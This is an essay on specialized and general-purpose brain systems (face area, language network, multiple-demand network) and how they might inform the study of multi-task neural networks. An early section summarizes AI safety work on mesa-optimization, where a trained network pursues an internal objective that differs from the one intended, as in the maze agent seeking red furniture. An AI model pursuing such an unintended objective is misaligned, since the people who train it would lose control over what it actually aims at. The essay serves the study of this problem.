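# General and Specialized Systems in the Human Brain as a Model for Multi-Task Neural Networks

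## The comparison and the terms it needs

Reading a sentence, recognizing a face and solving an unfamiliar puzzle use partly different regions of the human brain. Reading activates areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language and little else. Recognizing a face activates patches of visual cortex that respond much more to faces than to other objects. Solving the puzzle activates regions in the frontal and parietal lobes and in the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath them. These regions also become more active when people do mental arithmetic, hold digits in memory, or perform almost any other demanding task. Neuroscientists call them the multiple-demand (MD) network.

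A *domain-specific region* responds much more to one kind of content, such as faces or language, than to any other. A *domain-general region* responds to many kinds of content, usually more strongly as the task gets harder. Researchers argued for a long time over which description fits the brain, and they argued hardest over Broca's area, a small region in the left frontal lobe. It is named after Paul Broca, who announced in 1861 that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech. Some later researchers thought Broca's area was specialized for language, while others thought it had general functions such as working memory or the control of attention.

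Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that both camps were right. They scanned 40 people who read sentences and lists of nonwords. Groups of 13 to 16 of them also did each of six other tasks, which had easy and hard versions: arithmetic, two memory tasks, and three tests that require suppressing a habitual response. The scans showed two kinds of tissue side by side, each in at least 90% of the people. One kind responded more to sentences than to nonwords, and its response mostly did not depend on the difficulty of the other tasks. The other kind responded more to the hard version of nearly every task.

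The split is imperfect. One part of the language tissue also responded more to the harder verbal memory task and to the harder version of the Stroop test (naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color). One part of the domain-general tissue showed no reliable effect of difficulty in the verbal memory task. In *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, Fedorenko (2014) suggested that such overlap could come from smoothing, an analysis step that mixes signals from adjacent tissue, but noted that nobody had yet tested this with finer scans.

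Engineers face a similar question about artificial neural networks. They build one network, train it on many tasks, and then have to find out how the work divides inside it.

### One network, several tasks

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights. After each batch of examples, a training algorithm computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

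A *multi-task network* is one network that engineers train on several tasks at once. Take a network that receives photographs of streets and has to name the objects in view, estimate how far away each point is, and mark the pixels that belong to the road. Each task has its own loss, and training lowers a weighted sum of the three:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{objects}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{distance}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{road}}$$

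The engineer picks the λ values, which set how much each task counts. Each loss pushes on the weights that all three tasks share. When the losses push a weight in the same direction, training on one task improves the others. The outline of a parked car, for example, helps the network name the car and estimate its distance. If the losses conflict, the weight settles at a compromise that suits no task especially well.

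How often such conflicts arise depends on how much the tasks share. At one extreme, every task uses all the weights, and only an instruction in the input determines which output the network produces. Large language models are near this extreme because they use the same weights to translate a paragraph or correct a computer program, although many recent models process each piece of text with only some of their weights. At the other extreme, the engineer builds a separate network for each of the three tasks. The tasks can't interfere with each other, but the distance network has to learn about edges and surfaces from scratch, even though the object network has already learned about them. Many designs fall in between, with a shared trunk of early layers and a separate branch for each task.

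A network's wiring does not fully determine which parts each task uses. Even when every weight is available to every task, some units can end up mattering only for distance after training. A part is shared in the design if all tasks can use it, and shared in the result if they all do. The interesting case for a comparison with the brain is a network whose designer imposed no division, because any division in it came from training.

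### What fMRI measures

Most of the evidence on how human brains divide their work comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of cortex work harder, they use more oxygen, but the vessels deliver even more than the neurons need, and the scanner detects the surplus. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured blood flow and oxygen use separately while 40 volunteers did calculations. In the regions where the fMRI signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, but the signal itself increased by only 0.37%. Because these signal changes are so small, researchers use contrasts, subtracting the signal during one condition from the signal during another.

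The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Each one can represent about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* A voxel that responds to both arithmetic and memory may therefore contain neurons that respond to both, or two separate populations that each respond to one.

The fMRI signal also measures what neurons send to one another only indirectly. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes experiments that scanned monkeys while electrodes recorded from their neurons. The signal followed a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output. In some cases the blood response stayed at full strength even though the neurons had stopped firing. Logothetis concluded that researchers using fMRI can confuse excitation with inhibition, and that they cannot fairly compare regions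 by the size of the signal.

Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. The mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions whose signal usually falls during demanding tasks. Averaged over whole regions, rises in signal did go with rises in oxygen use, but falls in signal went with almost no change. The case for the MD network rests mainly on rises, so this result weakens it less, but a signal change in a single voxel is still weak evidence.

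### Finding the same region in different people

The exact positions of functional regions differ between brains, even after software has stretched every brain to fit one template. The traditional analysis averages each location across all participants anyway. Suppose a given spot belongs to the language areas in half the participants and to the MD network in the other half. The average will show a moderate response to both sentences and hard puzzles, so the spot will appear to do both jobs even though it does only one in each participant.

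Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) measured this misalignment in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*. They marked the 10% of voxels that responded most to language in each of 806 people and overlaid the maps. No voxel was in the top 10% in more than 82% of people. Aligning the brains by the folded surface of the cortex raised this maximum to 90%. *The Extended Language Network* (2026), which drew on 772 participants, notes that a fixed set of voxels will therefore include, in any one person, some that do not respond to language and possibly some that belong to the neighboring MD network.

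A *functional localizer* avoids the problem by finding the region in each person separately, using a short scan that compares two conditions. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the usual one for language in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*. A person in the scanner reads sentences, one word at a time, and strings of pronounceable nonwords such as "tuping" and "cusarists". Both involve reading letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. From the broad areas where language regions usually lie, the researchers keep the 10% of voxels that favor sentences most strongly in that person. They then measure the response of those voxels in a separate run of the scan, because choosing the voxels and measuring their response with the same data would inflate the result.

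The same method works for other regions. Comparing responses to faces with responses to objects finds face regions. To find MD regions, Tuckute and colleagues flashed squares on a grid and asked people to remember either four locations or eight. The language regions showed no response above the resting level in either condition, while the MD regions responded strongly in both and more strongly in the harder one.

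The region a localizer identifies can shift between scans of the same person. Keith Duncan (not the John Duncan of the Broca's area study), Pattamadilok and colleagues raised this problem in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* (2009), after scanning 45 volunteers twice. In the 24 people whom Tuckute and colleagues tested, the language voxels from two runs of the standard localizer had an overlap score of 0.75, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared voxels. That is good enough to study a region's typical response, but not to draw its border.

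The MD network was first identified from pooled results, so its apparent generality could have been an artifact of averaging. Fedorenko's 2014 review cites later studies that found the same overlap between different hard tasks within individual people, which averaging across people cannot explain.

### Active and needed

A region can be active during a task without the task depending on it. For example, when Tuckute and colleagues sped up their reading task from 450 to 200 milliseconds per word, the MD network's response to sentences rose. Fast reading may require the MD network, or the network may become active whenever a task becomes effortful, and people would understand the sentences just as well without it. Fedorenko treats this as an open question, and scanning alone cannot settle it.

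To show that a region is needed for an ability, researchers have to disturb the region or study people with an injury to it. The primer *Methods matter* (2018) sets out the classical logic. If damage to one area impairs function A and spares function B, researchers call this a dissociation. A single dissociation can be misleading, because A may simply be the more fragile ability. A double dissociation, in which damage to a different area impairs B and spares A, is stronger evidence. For example, some patients lose the ability to recognize faces but can still recognize objects, and others show the reverse. This pattern led researchers to try the faces-against-objects localizer. Stimulation is a temporary version of the same test. Researchers disturb a region with a magnetic pulse through the skull or a current through an electrode on the cortex, and see which abilities are impaired.

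Interference also has limits. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) describes the degeneracy principle, which holds that different brain systems can produce the same behavior. If a second system can take over, a lesion may cause no deficit even though the damaged region normally produced the behavior. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) points out a limit on what a deficit shows. If a lesion impairs a behavior, then damage to that region is enough to impair it, but damage elsewhere might do the same.

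The equivalent of a lesion in an artificial network is *ablation*, in which an engineer disables chosen units, for instance by setting their output to zero, and reruns all the tasks to see which get worse. Unlike with a stroke, the engineer can choose any unit, know exactly what is missing, undo the damage and try the next one. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) uses an artificial network for this reason, as a test bed for methods of measuring causal contributions in the brain, and notes that most lesion studies disturb one element at a time. Degeneracy makes that a problem in networks as well, because if either of two units can do a job, removing one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance, because suddenly setting its output to zero may put the remaining units into a state that never occurred in training.

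### Optimized and optimizing

The remaining term, optimizer, comes from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training an image classifier involves searching through possible weights until errors become rare, but most finished classifiers compute an answer without searching. A program that examines many possible chess moves and plays the one with the highest score is an optimizer.

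*Learned optimization*, or mesa-optimization (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), occurs when training produces a network that itself performs such a search. The base objective is the one that training selects for, and the programmers choose it. The *mesa-objective* is the one the trained network uses in its search, and nobody specifies it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its search might aim at doors or at red things, and its results in those mazes would not show which. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may skillfully navigate to the furniture.

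Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, so good behavior alone doesn't show that it is one. A network that always finds its way out of one maze may have stored the list of turns, or it may run a general procedure for finding paths. The only way to tell is to look inside the network or test it in a new maze. Looking inside is difficult because, as the same paper notes, "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. The paper also explains that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, insofar as it carries out a search, and that the network need not contain a separate agent. So containing a counterpart of the MD network would not by itself make an artificial network a case of learned optimization.

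The brain is relevant here because it is the only undisputed general problem solver that an outer process has produced. Evolution selected organisms, roughly, for how many copies of their genes they left behind. It gave plants fixed responses, but it gave humans brains that plan and pursue aims of their own, which is why some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to explain their terms, and they give a simple formula for why varied tasks should favor learned optimization, but they claim little for the comparison. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that an outer search can produce an inner one, but not how likely gradient descent, the usual training method for networks, is to do so. It also leaves unclear whether training corresponds to evolution, to one person's lifetime of learning, or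 to a mixture of the two.

Brain scans show specialized regions and a network that is active during nearly every difficult task, whereas the analogy treats the brain as a single optimizer. When one artificial network learns many tasks, does it divide up in the same way? If part of it becomes general, does that part search for options that serve an objective, or does it do something more modest, such as directing the specialized parts?

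## Regions specialized for faces, language and other minds

### The fusiform face area

The fusiform gyrus is a long fold on the underside of the brain that runs forward from the occipital lobe into the temporal lobe. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, scanned 15 people looking at photographs of faces and of assorted common objects. In 12 of the 15, a patch of this fold responded significantly more to the faces. Researchers call this patch the fusiform face area.

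The patch may respond more strongly to faces than to objects because faces hold attention better, or because it responds to anything alive or to any part of the human body. To separate these possibilities, Kanwisher and colleagues located the patch in each person and ran further comparisons on it. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces than to hands, which are also human. The difference between faces and hands remained when people had to judge whether each picture matched the previous one, which required close attention to both. Twenty years later, in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) wrote that this method of locating a region in each person had mattered more than the particular findings.

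McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, also found a face region, and showed that activation in the fusiform gyrus depends on what a stimulus is compared with. Flowers shown among meaningless shapes activated the fusiform gyrus in both hemispheres, but flowers shown among ordinary objects evoked no activation. Only a smaller region, mostly in the right hemisphere, responded specifically to faces. Tong and colleagues (2000) found that cat and cartoon faces activated this region as strongly as human faces, and concluded that it is tuned to faces as a broad category.

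Damage in this part of the brain can cause prosopagnosia, the inability to recognize familiar people by their faces. The lesions usually include the back part of the fusiform gyrus, according to Halgren (1999). But strokes and injuries rarely damage only one region, so the lesions alone do not show that damage to the face area causes the deficit.

Electrical stimulation is more precise. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford University described a man with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of his right temporal lobe, two of them over face-selective patches of the fusiform gyrus. When the researchers passed a current through this pair, he saw the faces of people in the room change shape, while objects looked normal. Current at a nearby pair of electrodes had no such effect. He could still name famous faces on a computer screen, so the current changed how faces looked without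 preventing him from recognizing them. This is direct evidence, though from only one patient, that activity in these patches contributes to seeing a face.

### Faces or expertise

According to the expertise hypothesis, the face area distinguishes similar members of any category the viewer knows well, and it responds to faces only because people are experts on them. Most people have practiced since birth and can tell apart thousands of faces that differ only slightly, but they have no comparable skill with houses or hands. The hypothesis predicts that people who become experts on something else will use the same region for it.

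Some of the early support came from behavioral experiments. Turning a picture upside down impairs face recognition more than recognition of most other things. *Beyond perceptual expertise*, a critical review, describes a well-known report that dog experts have similar trouble with upside-down dogs, and a later study that failed to replicate it.

Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr created experts from scratch by training people on Greebles, invented figures whose body shape marks their family and whose protrusions mark their gender, with the combination identifying the individual. Novices take longer to verify a Greeble's individual identity than its family. Trainees practice until this gap disappears, which researchers treat as a sign of expertise. In a 1999 study by Gauthier and colleagues, the contrast between Greebles and other objects revealed the face area only after training. *Interaction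 between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists similar findings for cars, birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters.

Critics replied that Greebles look like faces. In 2011 Brants and colleagues trained eight people on Greebles and found that the face area responded more to upright Greebles than to inverted ones, as it did for faces, both before and after training. After training, all eight said that the Greebles looked face-like. If the region responded to Greebles as it does to faces from the start, practice could not explain that response.

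Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reopened the question in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result ...*, dividing 16 students between two published training programs. One group learned the gender, family and individual identity of each Greeble. The other learned only gender and individual identity, with more names to memorize, in a program that Liu and colleagues believe resembles the one Brants and colleagues used. The face area's response to Greebles rose after training only in the first group. Neither group showed a clear difference between upright and inverted pictures, even for faces. Liu and colleagues also found that published measurements of this difference disagree, which weakens the main evidence from 2011.

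Each group had only eight people, so this result needs replication. It also poses a problem for the expertise hypothesis, because the second group spent ten sessions telling Greebles apart too. Practice in fine discrimination was evidently not enough to engage the face area, so the hypothesis has to specify which kind of practice does and why.

Higher-resolution scans have not settled the question either. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes scans with voxels one millimeter wide that again linked the region to expertise, and other scans suggesting that it contains several centers for different kinds of content. If there are several centers, the face area could resemble Broca's area, where coarse scans blur together neighboring tissue with different functions.

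Studies of patients can test whether one mechanism serves both faces and Greebles without relying on the size of a scanner signal. If it does, damage that ruins face recognition should also prevent people from becoming Greeble experts. In 2014 Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues trained two people with prosopagnosia caused by brain damage. Both learned Greebles as well as people without brain damage but did very badly in a matched training program with faces. This is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for expert recognition, though it does not rule out that the intact face area also helps with other well-practiced categories. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, reviewed the evidence up to then and concluded that face perception has its own cortical network, which it shares with few if any other functions. Later evidence better supports the weaker claim that the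 region responds much more to faces than to other things in people without special training, and that training may raise its response to some other objects.

### The language network

The language network is a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more strongly to sentences than to nonwords. Many scientists expected it to process arithmetic, music and computer code as well, because these also combine symbols into nested structures. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located the network in each participant and measured its response to arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music, the non-language functions most often attributed to it. They found little or no response.

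Computer code is a demanding test of whether the language network responds only to language, since code has a grammar, nested clauses and symbols that refer to things. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that the network did not respond consistently to code. *Distinct Neural Correlates of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Demand* reports that making a nonlinguistic task harder did not raise the response in any of ten language regions, some of them in the right hemisphere, and that the response fell in several.

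Researchers can also find the same language network without giving people anything to read. Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020), in *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization ...*, scanned seven people for about an hour or more each while they looked at a cross on a screen. They grouped regions whose signals rose and fell together, assuming that such regions belong to one network. One group had the expected layout of a language network. When the same people later read sentences and nonwords, that group responded more to the sentences than to the nonwords, while neighboring networks responded minimally or became less active.

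*The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (Benn, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in brain scans of healthy adults sorting objects into categories, the language network showed little activity, whereas the MD network was active. Some psychologists have proposed that language helps people sort by a single feature. To pick out the yellow things from a set of pictures, a person has to ignore shape and use, and silently holding the word "yellow" in mind might help. On this view, language should matter less for a category such as animals, whose members share many features. The scans showed no significant difference in the language network's activity between the two kinds of sorting.

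The same study tested people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Benn and colleagues found no special difficulty with single-feature categories in a sample with moderate aphasia, but three of five people with severe trouble finding words did have that difficulty. If words were necessary for such sorting, all five should have struggled. Benn and colleagues suggest that the three may also have had damage to the control regions next to the language areas.

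One nonverbal task does activate the language network. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responded strongly when people judged whether drawings showed plausible events, such as one person doing something to another. It responded less to the drawings than to sentences about such events. Two people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, could not name a single picture aloud, but both judged the drawings nearly as well as people without brain damage. The activity in healthy people may come from a habit of putting what they see into words, which the task does not require.

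### Reasoning without language

Formal logic is a difficult test of the claim that language is separate from thought, because its rules concern words such as "if", "not" and "all", and philosophers have long suspected that people reason in sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, tested the claim by scanning the brains of 29 adults, 17 to 23 of whom did each logic task.

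In the first task, participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to infer the rule. The researchers later revealed the rule and asked them to apply it to new lists. Subtracting the second stage from the first isolates the discovery of the rule. In the second task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In an easy problem, the premises are that if the block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large, so it is not yellow. A hard problem has the same first premise, but the second is that the block is yellow, so it is not large. In the third task, participants had to find the odd one out among four geometric patterns.

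The table gives the response of the language network to each contrast, in percent signal change.

| Task | Contrast | Difference in response |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (localizer) | sentences minus nonwords | 1.55 |
| Number lists | finding the rule minus applying it | 0.26 |
| Deduction | hard problems minus easy ones | −0.04 |
| Patterns | hard patterns minus easy ones | 0.15 |

Only the first two differences are statistically reliable, and the effect of finding a rule is about a sixth of the effect of reading sentences. The deduction problems activated the language network well above its resting level, about as much as ordinary sentences, because participants had to read them. The difficulty of the logic made no reliable difference to this activity, although participants were slower and less accurate on the hard problems. Kean and colleagues infer that the language network is used to read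 the premises and other regions are used to draw the conclusion. Those other regions vary with the task. The MD network responded to the number lists and the patterns, but not to the difficulty of deduction.

Kean and colleagues acknowledge that a scan could miss a brief contribution from language, so they also tested two men with extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. Both performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had marked difficulty, for example, working out who did what to whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." But S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number-list rules, and G.S. worked out 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a group of 40 people without brain damage, although comparing one person with a group can detect only large deficits. On a standard test of pattern completion, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, or 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations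 above the average for their ages.

Other parts of the brain could have taken over, especially in S.A., who was 45 when he suffered the damage and 78 when he took the tests. But G.S. had only two years to recover, and scans of healthy adults support the same conclusion as the patients' results. However, the deduction problems were verbal, so the patients could not attempt them. The evidence that deduction survives the loss of language therefore comes from the pattern test, which requires both deduction and induction.

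Other patient studies have found the opposite. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found that stroke patients with worse comprehension and naming also did worse on nonverbal problem solving, especially on problems that required relating several features. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* reviews these studies. Kean and colleagues respond that a large stroke often damages neighboring regions together, so two abilities can decline together without depending on each other. They therefore give more weight to a dissociation in one patient than to a correlation across many.

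Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment ...*, question whether the well-known patients have lost language at all. These patients have severe trouble with grammar, but they usually match single words to pictures well and may still talk to themselves silently. Patients who failed even at word matching did poorly on reasoning. The description fits S.A., who also scored well on matching words to pictures in the study of plausible events.

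The objection succeeds against the claim that these patients reason without any words, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that logical reasoning does not use the grammar of natural language, because they have largely lost that grammar. It also does not affect the evidence from the scans. All of this evidence comes from adults, however, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether children need language to learn to reason.

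### Reasoning about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. The usual localizer compares brain responses to two kinds of short story. In one, a person has a false belief, for example about where an object is. In the other, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both stories require similar reading and inference about a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the false belief is in someone's mind.

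*Re-imaging the intentional stance* reports that the false-belief stories produce stronger responses in the temporo-parietal junction of both hemispheres (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet), in the precuneus on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and in the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher had established the importance of the temporo-parietal junction in 2003, when they found that it responded more to stories about a character's thoughts than to stories describing people's physical appearance. The stories about appearance produced no more response than stories about objects.

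The regions are not equally selective. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* cites a study in which the medial prefrontal cortex responded equally to stories about a person's thoughts and stories about the person's appearance or bodily sensations. Some researchers link even the temporo-parietal junction to perspectives in general, including ones that involve no mind. The photograph control only partly answers this objection, because a photograph is only one kind of perspective.

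The localizer stories are verbal, so the theory-of-mind network might respond to them simply because they contain language. Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, had 43 people listen to stories and dialogues, watch silent films about characters with thoughts and plans, and listen to a factual text. They measured how similarly a region's activity rose and fell in different people, which indicates how strongly the material drives it. The theory-of-mind network tracked both the films and the stories, but tracked the factual text only weakly. The language network tracked speech more closely than silent film, even when the speech did not concern mental states. Some patients with severely impaired grammar pass false-belief tests, which also suggests that the two networks are separate.

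Studies of brain damage and stimulation also link the temporo-parietal junction to reasoning about other minds. In 2004 Dana Samson and colleagues described three patients with damage around the left temporo-parietal junction who had trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over the right temporo-parietal junction while people made moral judgments. People judged failed attempts to harm someone as more permissible than they did when the pulses were applied at a control site. They seemed to give less weight to the intention and more to the harmless outcome. These small studies show that the region contributes to such judgments, but it may also have other functions.

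### Similar operations in separate circuits

Understanding a sentence involves operations that many other activities also require. In "The reporter who the senator attacked admitted the error", a reader who reaches "attacked" has to retrieve "reporter" from memory to know who was attacked. People retrieve information from memory in mental arithmetic too. Readers also predict upcoming words and build phrases into larger structures, much as listeners do with melodies. One general circuit might retrieve, predict and combine for every kind of content, drawing on knowledge stored elsewhere, or each specialized circuit might carry out these operations on its own material.

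Researchers can test the two arrangements by measuring how much work each word demands. A common measure of prediction is surprisal,

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where P is the probability of the word $w_t$ given the words before it. A word that everyone expects has a surprisal near zero, and an improbable word has a high one. A circuit that predicts words should work harder when surprisal rises. Other measures track how far back a reader must reach to connect two words.

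*Similarity of Computations Across Domains Does Not Imply Shared Implementation* reviews evidence that the language network responds to many demands of comprehension, while the MD network, the best candidate for a general circuit, is not sensitive to linguistic variables. The review attributes earlier findings to the contrary to flawed methods, but allows that some less central aspect of comprehension may turn out to need the MD network. It concludes that the circuits that store knowledge of words and grammar also do the retrieving, predicting and combining. Kean and colleagues likewise conclude that connecting distant words, which takes working memory, happens within the language network.

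Some behavioral evidence suggests that language shares machinery with other abilities. According to the shared syntactic resource hypothesis, music and language have different rules but use common machinery to apply them. *Cross-Domain Priming From Mathematics to Relative-Clause Attachment* describes this idea and tests a related one. In "the daughter of the teacher who lived in Paris", either person may have lived there. French listeners leaned toward one reading after solving an arithmetic expression with the matching structure. Mathematics and language therefore influence each other at an abstract level. This could happen because one circuit builds both structures or because separate circuits exchange information, and the change in people's interpretations is consistent with both explanations. Separate networks do have to communicate. The deduction problems, for instance, had to pass from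 the language network to whatever regions solved them.

If two tasks need the same operation, that is weak evidence that one part of the brain performs it for both. Stronger evidence would be a region whose response, within individual people, rises with the demand for that operation in both tasks, and whose damage impairs both. Separate regions are also weak evidence of different operations, because two circuits may run the same procedure on different material, just as two programs can each contain a copy of the same sorting routine. Scans and lesions show where processing happens, but on their own they provide little evidence about whether separate circuits work in the same way.

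## The multiple-demand network: where it is and what activates it

Face regions and language regions respond to little outside their own kind of content, whereas the MD network responds to many kinds of mental demand. Researchers first noticed this pattern by comparing unrelated studies. Duncan and Owen (2000), in *Common regions of the human frontal lobe recruited by diverse cognitive demands*, reviewed imaging studies of many mental demands, including aspects of perception, and compared where in the frontal lobe each demand raised activity. They reported "a striking regularity" in which many demands activated the same few regions. Two are on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, and a third, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, is on its inner surface. Much of the remaining frontal cortex was largely insensitive to the demands. *On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent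 network* points out that Duncan and Owen took this as evidence of specialization within the frontal lobe, and that the idea of a network came later.

The review pooled studies of different people, which could have created the apparent overlap, as it had in Broca's area. In recordings from monkeys, many neurons in the frontal and parietal lobes adjust their responses to the current task, but larger brains tend to have more differentiated regions, so the human counterparts might be more specialized.

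### Seven tasks in individual brains

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, looked for the overlap within individuals. They used the same seven tasks as the Broca's area study, each with an easy and a hard version.

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Read a string, then say whether a given item was in it | sentences | nonwords |
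| Add three numbers to a starting number | numbers from 2 to 4 | numbers from 6 to 8 |
| Remember locations on a grid | four locations | eight locations |
| Remember digits written as words | four digits | eight digits |
| Press the button numbered like the odd digit out | 100 (the 1 is in first position) | 212 (the 1 is in second position) |
| The same with position words | the odd word is in the position it names | the odd word is elsewhere, as in "middle, middle, left" |
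| Name the color of a word's letters | words such as "huge" | color words, half of them in a mismatched color |

The researchers used the reading task to find MD regions in each person, but reversed the usual language contrast and kept the voxels that responded more to nonwords than to sentences. Nonwords are harder to remember. Participants answered correctly 80% of the time after nonwords and 85% after sentences, and took about 110 milliseconds longer after nonwords. The researchers looked for these voxels in nine areas of each hemisphere, then measured their responses to the other six tasks.

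Most of the 18 regions responded more strongly to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. Shared materials or movements cannot explain this overlap, because the materials ranged from words to grid locations, and in one task people spoke their answers instead of pressing a button. The mental operations also varied, from calculating to suppressing a habit. Eye movements are harder to rule out, because parts of the MD network resemble regions that control the eyes, and remembering eight locations probably requires more looking around than remembering four. But the reading and color-naming tasks also activated the network, and they presented everything at the center of gaze.

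Any large piece of cortex might contain a few voxels that pass such a test by chance. Fedorenko and colleagues checked for this in the temporal poles, the front tips of the temporal lobes. Just under half of the participants had some voxels there that responded more strongly to nonwords, but this difference disappeared in a separate run of the scan, and the same voxels showed no effect of difficulty in any other task.

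The results were weakest in the front of the lateral frontal lobe and in the left anterior cingulate, even though the cingulate was one of Duncan and Owen's original regions. Fedorenko and colleagues propose that the network gives people the flexibility to solve new problems, such as a car breaking down on the highway. The scans fit this proposal but do not test it, because participants were following instructions on short, repetitive tasks.

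### Why difficulty defines the network

Researchers define the MD network by the difference between hard and easy versions of a task, because almost any task activates much of the brain compared with rest. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* describes scans of 60 people doing 12 parts of an intelligence test. The activity maps for any two parts, each compared with rest, had an overlap score of at least 0.7, with an average of 0.8. But this overlap includes regions used in any test, such as those for paying attention to the items and giving answers.

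A hard-minus-easy contrast removes most of what the two versions share. In the simplest case, a region's response is the sum of a part $C$, which reflects the stimuli and movements common to both versions, and a part $D$, which reflects the demand:

$$R_{\text{hard}} - R_{\text{easy}} = (C + D_{\text{hard}}) - (C + D_{\text{easy}}) = D_{\text{hard}} - D_{\text{easy}}$$

In practice, the hard and easy versions of a task usually differ in more than difficulty. The hard grid task, for example, shows two squares at a time, while the easy one shows one. The definition therefore requires many different tasks, because the extra squares could explain a difference in brain activity in the grid task but not in the color-naming task.

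Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, show how much the choice of contrast matters. They scanned 37 people doing the n-back, a memory task in which a person watches or listens to a series of items and presses a button when the current item matches an earlier one. The earlier item was the previous one in the easy version and the one three steps back in the hard version. The items were pictures of faces and houses on one day and sounds, such as a lion's roar or a bell, on another.

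Subtracting activity in the easy task from activity in the hard task gave essentially identical maps for pictures and sounds, in the cortex and in deeper structures. But when the easy task was compared with rest, most MD regions responded more to pictures, and just outside them, regions that preferred pictures alternated with regions that preferred sounds. A researcher using only the comparison with rest might have described the network as mainly visual. The auditory version was harder for participants at both levels, but this did not change the pattern. Because both versions used the same memory procedure, the experiment shows only that the effect of difficulty does not depend on the sense involved. Evidence that the effect extends to different mental operations comes from studies such as the one with seven tasks.

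The hard-minus-easy contrast can also pick up regions outside the network that the network influences. In the 2013 study, harder tasks raised activity in parts of the visual system at the back of the brain, which Fedorenko and colleagues attributed to attention strengthening the visual signal. They therefore restricted their main analysis to the frontal and parietal lobes.

### Ten core areas per hemisphere

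The seven-task study identified regions by voxels within large anatomical zones, which left their exact borders uncertain. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) mapped the network more precisely in 449 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. The project divides each hemisphere of the cortex into 180 areas, with borders where several measurements change together. These include the thickness of the cortex, its myelin content (myelin is the fatty insulation around nerve fibers), its responses to tasks, and how its signal at rest correlates with signals elsewhere in the brain. A program then finds each area in each person, which reduces the blurring caused by ordinary averaging across people.

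Assem and colleagues combined three contrasts:

- A 2-back memory task with pictures minus a 0-back task, in which people only had to recognize one fixed target.
- A hard reasoning task minus an easy one. In the hard version, people worked out whether two objects differed in shape or texture and judged whether a second pair differed in the same way.
- Spoken arithmetic problems minus spoken stories.

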